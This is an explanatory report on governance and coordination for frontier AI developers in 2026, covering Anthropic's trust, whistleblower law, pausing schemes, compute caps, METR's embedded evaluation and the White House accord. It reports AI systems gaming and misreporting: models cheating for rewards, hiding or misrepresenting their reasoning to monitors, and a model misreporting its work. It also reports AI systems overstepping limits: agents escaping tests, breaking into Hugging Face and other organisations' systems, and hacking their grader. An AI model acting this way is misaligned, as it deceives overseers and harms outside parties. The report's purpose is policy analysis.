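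The trust has the majority of the board, but its power is indirect. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) cites the prospectus to show that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Both descriptions can be right, because trustees who dislike a planned launch cannot forbid it themselves but can replace directors until the board forbids it.

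Even that route has an obstacle, because the trust can freely choose only three of the board's seven directors. Its fourth is a "designated" director. If the trust nominates someone to that seat, or removes the person in it without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to a vote of employees, as 凤凰网 reports. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. Listed companies normally need independent directors there, but Anthropic used an exemption for companies where one holder controls the board, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

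Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, goes further, concluding from a close reading of the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the new terms moved the power to overrule it from investors to insiders. That gives better protection against shareholders who want faster profits, but none against founders who have talked themselves into a risky launch and have their employees' support.

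The trust has also been slow to use the power it has. Under the rules before the listing, it chose four of seven directors, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties. It filled its fourth seat about a month before one of its directors resigned in May 2026, and the vacancy was still open in late October. The board was therefore split three to three for most of the year, which left Amodei with the deciding vote. In February, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the trust's directors were not yet a majority.

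The prospectus describes trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In October 2026 the four trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity, the former central banker Ben Bernanke, the security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. They are distinguished and have no obvious reason to favour Anthropic's profits, but none of them made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not a safety body. The trustees could probably spot a dishonest executive but would need outside help to judge whether a model was hiding its reasoning.

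OpenAI has a stricter rule than Anthropic but less independent overseers. On safety issues, OpenAI's directors are barred from considering shareholders' interests, while Anthropic's must balance those interests against safety. But Anthropic's trustees are separate from its board, whereas most of the people who oversee OpenAI's company for the nonprofit can also serve as the company's directors.

Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. Once their share is gone, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so outsiders cannot replace all the directors they vote for in a single year. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on. According to KSL, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions if someone else acquired the trust's share.

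### Employees as a check

OpenAI's staff defeated its board in 2023 without a formal vote, by threatening to leave. Frontier developers depend on a few hundred researchers whom rivals would gladly hire, so such threats give staff influence over the company. That influence makes a company more cautious only if the staff want caution. OpenAI's staff wanted their chief executive back, and many of them stood to lose money if he stayed away.

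Staff who leave one at a time have less effect. In May 2024 two leaders of OpenAI's safety work resigned. TIME reported that one of them, Jan Leike, complained that OpenAI had let safety come second to "shiny products." He soon moved to Anthropic. Altman accepted the criticism and said there was more to do. Staff who resign this way warn the public and may help a more careful rival, but they leave fewer people inside to object next time.

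Until that month, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take back shares that departing staff had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. It withdrew the terms after journalists exposed them, and said it had never taken anyone's shares.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks, to support a culture of open criticism, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they mostly protect people who report crimes, and many of the dangers they worried about involved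 no crime.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nothing illegal has happened. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and pass reports on to directors every quarter. This gives directors a source of information that doesn't depend on the chief executive's openness.

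The protection is narrower than the letter's demands. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, and it does not protect staff who take confidential information to the press. In Europe, whistleblower rules have covered the EU's AI Act since August 2026, but they too apply only to reports of broken rules.

Any such law also cannot make executives act on a warning. The two OpenAI employees who warned of poor monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in reached top executives, who put the release schedule first. A legal right to report helps most when the report goes to someone who can stop the work and has no launch date to meet.

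In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They told Axios that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. The models have become hard to contain in tests, are good at cheating for rewards, and sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some staff think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

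Staff who knew directly what releasing the models could mean also told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back even when that was costly. Anonymous sources cannot show how widespread a view is, and worried people have more reason to call a reporter. Still, two dozen is a lot of people, and some work at the two companies.

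One remedy under discussion is to keep the strongest models for internal use. Customers would not use these models and most rules on release would not apply to them, so employees would be almost the only people in a position to object. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Anthropic's Class E shares give its staff a formal vote, which is unusual. In a dispute between the founders and the trust, employees could decide the outcome. They know far more than public shareholders about what the models do. But most of them own company stock and work for the founders, so they aren't impartial.

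### Can structure replace outside rules?

There is a reasonable case for relying on company structure, because directors can see a model before its release and act within days, without a new law. OpenAI's safety committee reviews development as well as release, whereas most regulation applies later. A legislature would struggle to write a rule for a fault nobody had foreseen, such as GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to misreport its work, but a committee can refuse to launch the model.

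But OpenAI's own history is evidence against relying on structure alone. Its leaders proposed to remove the nonprofit's control, and that control survived because two elected officials had the legal authority to object. The strictest safety rule in the company's charter came out of negotiations with those officials. They had this authority only because OpenAI started as a charity. Google and Meta did not start as charities, and founders with extra votes control both companies, with no trust or nonprofit above them.

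Investors can also exert pressure without votes. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power and has $131 billion on hand. It will need customers, lenders or new shareholders to cover the difference, and any of them can withdraw. OpenAI agreed in its 2025 restructuring to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, according to Fortune (2025). Even if their legal position were secure, trustees who wanted to halt work for a year would have to consider whether the company could pay its bills.

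When mission and capital have clearly conflicted, companies have usually compromised the mission somewhat. OpenAI accepted investors in 2019 because it could not afford its mission without them, took Altman back in 2023 and gave up the profit caps in 2025. But the two don't always conflict. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced a six-week delay to its next model, eleven days after its listing. Investors may have thought that a short delay would cost them less than a disaster, but they have not yet had to react to a long delay.

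A trust can do even less about rivals. If all of Anthropic's directors voted to stop, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers could carry on. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic treats slowing down as something for the whole industry to do, and warns that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. A trustee with no money at stake might read that and sincerely decide that humanity is better off if Anthropic stays ahead.

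Removing the profit motive doesn't end the race between developers. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams cut safety because they don't want a rival to succeed, even if no money is at stake. Directors who believe their company is more careful than its rivals may mind losing more than directors who only want a good return.

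## How could developers coordinate, and how would anyone check?

A board or trust can restrain only its own company. To slow the whole industry, developers would have to accept limits together. They have tried or discussed several ways to do this, which the table lists from least to most demanding.

| Mechanism | What developers exchange | What it costs them | How one could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
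| Sharing information | Warnings about attacks, flaws and incidents | Embarrassment and a few secrets | Keep quiet about the worst incidents |
| Testing each other's models | Access to models, with some safeguards off | Staff time and public criticism from a rival | Use the access to copy the model |
| Common safety standards | Promises to run the same tests and meet the same bar | Launches that miss the bar | Train models to pass the tests |
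| Agreed pauses | Promises to stop when anyone finds a dangerous capability | Revenue and research time | Test badly, or carry on in secret |
| Limits on pace | A standing limit on capability research | Part of every future advance | Hide chips, or call the research something else |

### Warnings, joint tests and standards

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta had joined by 2025, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). The Forum pays for independent safety research, and in March 2025 it announced a voluntary agreement under which members tell each other about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities.

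Sharing warnings about ways to get past safeguards is the easiest kind of coordination. A trick that works on one company's model will often work on its rivals' models too, and a warning about it does little to help a rival build a better model. But Felstead found very few public details of how the sharing works. A company that has had an embarrassing incident can report it late or vaguely, and the other companies can't tell what it left out.

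In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, with some safeguards switched off, and published the findings that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than Claude to help with dangerous requests. OpenAI found that Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more of them and made more mistakes.

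Such tests may catch problems that a company's own tests miss, because every company has blind spots and another company may not share them. But the models were already on sale, so the results could not stop a launch. The exchange also required trust between the companies. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing it of breaking terms that forbid customers from using the model to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests.

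Because each company used its own tests, nobody could compare all the models on one scale. Common standards would make that comparison possible. Amodei included them in the second step of his September plan, in which companies in democratic countries would also limit the rate of unchecked progress. A standard most burdens the developer whose model would fail it, so companies negotiating one will tend to settle on requirements that all their models already meet.

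### Coordinated pausing, step by step

The most detailed plan for an agreed pause predates the current models. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed that all frontier developers stop certain work whenever one of them discovers a sufficiently dangerous capability. Their scheme has five steps:

1. **Evaluation.** The developer or an outside tester tries to draw dangerous capabilities out of a frontier model, such as finding software flaws or designing biological weapons.
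2. **Individual pause.** If the model fails, its developer stops training it, holds back its release and that of similar models, restricts access to similar models already on sale, and publishes no related research.
3. **Coordinated pause.** The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. **Investigation.** The developer isolates the model, works out why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls on its use.
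5. **Resumption.** Work restarts once the model reaches a safety threshold, which might sensibly be stricter than the threshold for pausing.

Unlike a general moratorium, this scheme requires developers to stop only when a test gives them a reason to. Its effect depends heavily on how dangerous a capability must be and which models count as similar, but Alaga and Schuett leave both questions open. OpenAI found in 2026 that Astra had reached its Critical level for hacking. If the scheme had used that level, Anthropic and Google would have had to stop work on comparable models until someone judged the safeguards good enough.

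The scheme also bars members from publishing the weights of frontier models, so most of the main Chinese developers could not join without changing how they release models.

Alaga and Schuett compare four versions, which differ mainly in who has power over the pause.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who tells the other developers | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
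| Voluntary | Developers or outsiders | Nobody directly; results are public | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Contract | An outside auditor | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, through penalties | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Law | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

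Alaga and Schuett prefer any of the other versions to the voluntary one, which they regard as a stopgap. A contract is firmer, but in many countries a court will make a company that breaks one pay damages rather than do what it promised. A $1 billion penalty would not stop a developer that expects to earn $5 billion by launching first, so Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue.

Alaga and Schuett think a shared auditor comes closest to being both useful and achievable. It would apply the same tests and thresholds to every developer, and developers would not have to negotiate with each other directly, which might reduce the legal risk under competition law. A trusted auditor could be enough in a stag hunt, where each developer prefers to cooperate if the others do, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by defecting whatever the others do. Alaga and Schuett want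 the law to require testing and pausing eventually, partly because only that version puts an elected government in charge of the decision.

The scheme gives developers a reason to share safety methods, since one company's failure stops everybody, but also a reason to avoid finding problems. Developers could train their models to pass the tests, or test one version and release another. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 showed that auditors examined a different version from the one the company released. Alaga and Schuett suggest keeping some test questions secret, and having the companies that supply computing power check that the released model's digital fingerprint matches the tested model's.

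Developers could also abuse the power to trigger a pause, either to hold rivals back when they are ahead or to catch up when they are behind. It is also unclear what research would be allowed during a pause. If researchers keep improving their methods, even for safety, capabilities could jump when the pause ends.

Alaga and Schuett thought the danger of China catching up was exaggerated, partly because Chinese companies had little incentive to build frontier language models. That reason is much less convincing now. Their other reasons, that pauses would be short and that export controls limit China's supply of chips, are still somewhat persuasive. Interest in a pause has grown since. In June 2026 Anthropic asked developers, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin building their own successors, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may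 soon begin recursive self-improvement*.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to do something more drastic than pause. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI, OpenAI would help it instead of competing with it. The company was concerned that the last stage of development might become a race that leaves no time for precautions. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a rival's withdrawal would let the leader be more careful.

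The trigger is hard to apply because it depends on OpenAI's judgements about its own competitors. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work," which leaves open which work counts and how much autonomy is enough. The Charter says a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, with details to be settled case by case.

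Suppose that OpenAI and two rivals each have a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. Both rivals would pass the test for receiving OpenAI's assistance, but OpenAI would pass it too, and no project would be clearly ahead for OpenAI to assist. OpenAI would also have to call a rival "value-aligned" even though the rival's founders might well have left OpenAI over disagreements with its leaders.

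The clause was still in the Charter in 2025, when Felstead quoted it, but OpenAI has never announced that it was acting on it. Other developers would be unwise to rely on the clause, because OpenAI can withdraw it like any other voluntary promise. OpenAI now has shareholders who would lose heavily if it gave up its own models to help a competitor. An agreement not to compete is also what competition law most often forbids.

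### Capping the computing power for research

Developers may put off a pause because it is all or nothing. A limit on pace lets research continue more slowly. The simplest limit is a cap on the share of a company's computing power that it may spend on making models more capable.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) illustrates a cap with a hypothetical company that spends 64% of its computing power on capability research and 19% on serving customers. Under the cap, capability research falls to 19% and serving customers rises to 51%. Most of the rest goes to safeguards and to research that does not make models more capable.

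If the company has a million chips, the number doing capability research drops from 640,000 to 190,000, a cut of about 70%. Progress might slow by less. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, treats software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If the researchers contribute as much labour as before, progress continues at 0.30^0.45, or about 58%, of its old speed. If AI agents running on those same chips do all the work, labour also falls by 70%, and progress slows by 70%.

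A cap becomes less effective as companies buy more chips. If this company doubles its chips every year, 19% of its total will exceed the original 640,000 after about 21 months. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the period of very rapid self-improvement by about a year. They expect that delay to be too short to prevent AI from escaping human control, and would use the year to put more lasting rules in place.

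The AI Futures Project's earlier proposal, *How to pace the US frontier*, set minimums for other uses instead. Companies would spend at least 70% of their computing power on customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. To stop companies from disguising capability research as safety work, the proposal would make them publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so rivals would benefit from research the cheating company had paid for.

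Developers could also use their customers as a loophole. A developer might sell computing power to an outside firm, have the firm generate training data, and buy the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid developers from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

It is not obvious that customers should gain. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator that wants more safety research but will accept only a limited delay to new capabilities. In the model, taking computing power for this research from customers, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best rule he tested that also takes some from capability research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. But his regulator rules out long delays in advance, so the result is little evidence about a cap meant to cause one.

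### Making new models wait

The other main design would make developers wait before using a new model to help build the next one. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's proposal for a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen substantially. It would apply to models significantly more capable than earlier ones. Customers could use such a model during the wait, but the developer could not use it to improve future frontier models.

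Research continues with the previous model during the wait, so a 60-day wait delays the next model by less than 60 days. Suppose the next model takes 60 days to build with the previous model's help. The table shows how long it takes if the new model makes research 1.2 or 2 times as fast.

| Speed of research with the new model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 50 days | 52 days | 60 days |
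| 2 times as fast | 30 days | 37 days | 60 days |

For example, with the 14-day wait and a doubling of speed, the researchers do 14 of the 60 days' work at the old speed. They finish the remaining 46 days' work in 23 days, for a total of 37 days.

The wait is a small burden when each model is only slightly better than the last, and a much larger one when models are improving quickly. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage, because people who doubt that AI will speed up research much have little reason to object to the rule. The group suggested a wait of about nine months.

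As an experiment, Anthropic has promised that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for capability research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the period could grow. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless.

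The estimates support him on the size of the effect. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland's median estimate is that maintaining a 14-day wait throughout would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, he estimates delays of about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively.

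All these figures come from versions of the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. But unless the figures are far too low, a 60-day wait would not provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

Delaying a training run does even less if research continues, because researchers can use all the better methods they find during the delay once training begins. Lifland estimates that putting off the main stage of training by six weeks, as he believes Anthropic is doing with its next model, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

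elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate caps as about as good as delays or slightly better, and would ideally use both. A cap slows research immediately, while a delay has its greatest effect later, when AI does most of the research. A delay also gives outsiders time to find faults in a model before it can influence its successor, which a cap does not. That seems a good reason to want at least a short delay, even if it buys little time.

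### Accounting for every chip

A developer could evade either limit by using chips nobody is watching. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan for slowing AI therefore needs audited accounts of computing power. An auditor has to confirm that the chips it can see are doing what the company says, and that the company has no others.

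Even a waiting period needs such accounts. The auditor must check that the developer isn't using the restricted model for internal jobs, getting an outside firm to do its research with the model, or using a rival's newer model instead.

Larsen and Dean describe how the accounts could work. The company would record every job on its chips, including who started it, which chips it used, how long it ran, and what code and data it used. AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, counting work that improved both safety and capabilities as capability research. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 projects chosen at random from outside capability research. A third-party auditor would verify the report.

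In a supplement to the proposal, Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a real limit would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think extra auditing could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company that reports using 15% for capability research might be using 21%, which is 40% more than it reported. Rivals might accept that error in a first agreement, but not if they believed a small lead would decide the race.

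### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in each company to look for problems that records of computing power don't reveal, such as a model deceiving its users or staff ignoring warnings. He called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators station inside large banks.

Anthropic began giving outside evaluators internal access in October 2026, starting with six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors,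 so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

METR is also one of the four assessors in OpenAI's November pilot. The table compares both companies' terms with those of resident bank examiners in the United States.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI | Resident bank examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sends them | The company invites them | The company invites them | A government regulator |
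| What they can see | Roughly what an employee can | What each agreement covers, from a secure environment on site | Whatever the regulator needs, by law |
| Who can redact | Anthropic | OpenAI, for confidential information | Examiners rarely publish |
| Who can delay or block a report | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can ask for a delay | The bank has no say |
| Power to order changes | None | None | The regulator can give orders and impose fines |

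It matters a lot that METR can publish its conclusions even if Anthropic dislikes them, as Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR may also disclose that Anthropic has made redactions, and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. A request for delay can do more harm than a redaction if the report concerns a model Anthropic is about to release.

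The comparison with banks is much weaker on authority. A month before the six began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not one, because it had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke, too few staff, and close social ties to people in the industry, some of whom worked in the same building. Anthropic's criteria for independence exclude evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially, but not friends or former housemates, whom the rules for accountants might disqualify.

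Giving evaluators the authority to compel changes would help, but it would not guarantee action. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had noticed serious weaknesses but failed to make the bank fix them quickly enough. METR lacks that authority. It can tell the public what it finds but cannot make Anthropic act on its findings.

### What METR found at Anthropic

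Before the October arrangement, METR had already started a large study inside Anthropic to estimate how much faster the company was improving its models and how much of the speed-up came from AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, starting on 12 August. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

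METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on the main measure, an index that combines many benchmarks, had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

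The estimate is uncertain. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3, and its estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. The drop could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more chips, and that METR credited AI with the effect of both. In his formula, when labour and computing power grow together, labour accounts for 55% of the gain, which would reduce AI's share of the speed-up to about 44% (55% of 80%). He argues that this strengthens the case for limiting the computing power used for research. If he is right, a waiting period that affects only which model the researchers use would leave much of the speed-up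 in place.

METR also criticised the risk report that Anthropic published in August. According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ..." In a private version, which METR was allowed to read, the company put its central estimate just under 2 and added that it might plausibly have exceeded that. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

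The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. But Anthropic's scaling policy treats a doubling in the pace of progress as one mark of a "highly capable" model, and the company's remaining duties to delay apply only to such models. Anthropic had resolved a borderline result in its own favour, and outsiders could not have known that without access to the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

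Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so readers who saw it might not have reached METR's conclusion.

Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers." That is a fair reason, but those same developers would need convincing before they agreed to slow down alongside Anthropic, and without the evidence they would have to take METR's word.

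OpenAI may be willing to, since METR also works there. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett could name only one organisation ready to serve as a shared auditor, ARC Evals, which has since become METR. METR now has staff or agreements at two of the three leading developers, but under the announced terms it cannot call a pause at either company or warn one that the other's model has failed a test.

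## What happened when the leading developers agreed to slow down?

The events that led the developers to call for a slowdown began in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face's systems to find the test's answers.

Amodei later said it would have been a mistake for rival companies to treat this as OpenAI's problem, because similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta had also disclosed an incident.

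Amodei was also alarmed by how the agents worked together. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the agents tried to hack the program that graded them. They did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. Nobody can check that forecast in advance, but its reasoning applies to every frontier developer, since all were making their models more capable and none could be sure that its own were free of these faults.

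### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published a short open letter, "Pacing the Frontier." Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without stopping development. On the first day 1,134 people signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026). By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog.

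The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists several very senior signatories, including Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. By one count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, which thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Hardly anyone from Musk's xAI seems to have signed.

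OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies, so it was not a staff revolt. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, Axios reported.

The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let people deliberately slow automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" and that the world lacked the tools to do so. In its endorsement, OpenAI put the need for pacing "at some point in the future."

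Because the request was modest, people who disagreed about nearly everything else could sign it. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many people at these companies want the option of slowing down, but weak evidence about when they would use it.

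Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter was too mild. He complained that a phrase like "emerging risks" lets the public think of models hacking companies, while many signatories have in mind AI that could replace humanity. Thezvi agrees that the ambiguity was deliberate but defends it as necessary to get so many signatures.

The signatories turned to Washington because they thought no company could safely slow down alone. A government could hold every company to the same rules at the same time and check that they obeyed. But the US government had no way to slow the whole field. The Trump administration had spent the previous two months restricting individual models with few published rules, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply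 with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full launch of another.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei went further than the letter and argued that developers should start slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI, and that the Hugging Face attack showed what could go wrong if safety work fell behind. He proposed three steps:

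1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this step at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress." Amodei warned that some of this coordination would be legally difficult and need government support.
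3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and they can verify compliance.

The steps need not happen in that order, and Amodei expected some to be much harder than others. Embedded evaluators make a slowdown easier to verify, but the slowdown itself begins with the limits in the second step. His summary of the plan gives no figure for those limits.

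*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning that if democratic countries slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. If American companies were six months ahead, for example, they could slow down by at most six months. Amodei also hoped that slowing down would give safety research an extra year or two. But the main Chinese developers are only some months behind, so by his own reasoning the second step could not provide that much time unless the third also succeeded.

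### Nine hours of agreement

Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington. About an hour later Musk quoted it on X and wrote "Dario is right." This surprised people in the industry because he had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. At 12:30 p.m. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote of the essay that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct."

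By the evening of 12 September, the leaders of four competing developers had publicly backed a slower pace. If the developers are in a stag hunt, such statements can help by making each more confident that the others will hold back. But they are easy to make. Musk and Altman endorsed the idea in a sentence, Hassabis left the details open, and none of the three announced a limit for his own company.

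In an interview released the same day, Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, a decision that might cost the company money. He said it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. That removed one source of pressure for quick results, but OpenAI still needed capital, and by the end of the month it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

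David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, doubted the four. Late that night he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture," or an election-season trick. Regulatory capture is when rules serve the companies they are meant to restrain. An expensive licensing system, for instance, would be harder for a new competitor to afford than for OpenAI.

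Sacks had reason to be suspicious. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were demanding action on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. A chief executive could have supported Amodei for that reason without wanting to slow down.

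But Sacks's dare is a poor test of sincerity. A developer can honestly want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first, because it expects to lose its position and achieve little. A better test would be to offer all the developers the same limit, with inspections, and see who refuses. The dare is fairer for steps that a company can take alone without giving up much, such as admitting evaluators.

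### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, seventeen days after Amodei's essay, company leaders signed a document with Trump at the White House. Its title, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, used the term that Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use instead of "artificial intelligence." The signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia.

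The text takes up about a page. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of it, including four layers of "controls and audits" that each company should set up:

- **Internal controls** monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
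- **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator** independently assesses whether the controls work.
- **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

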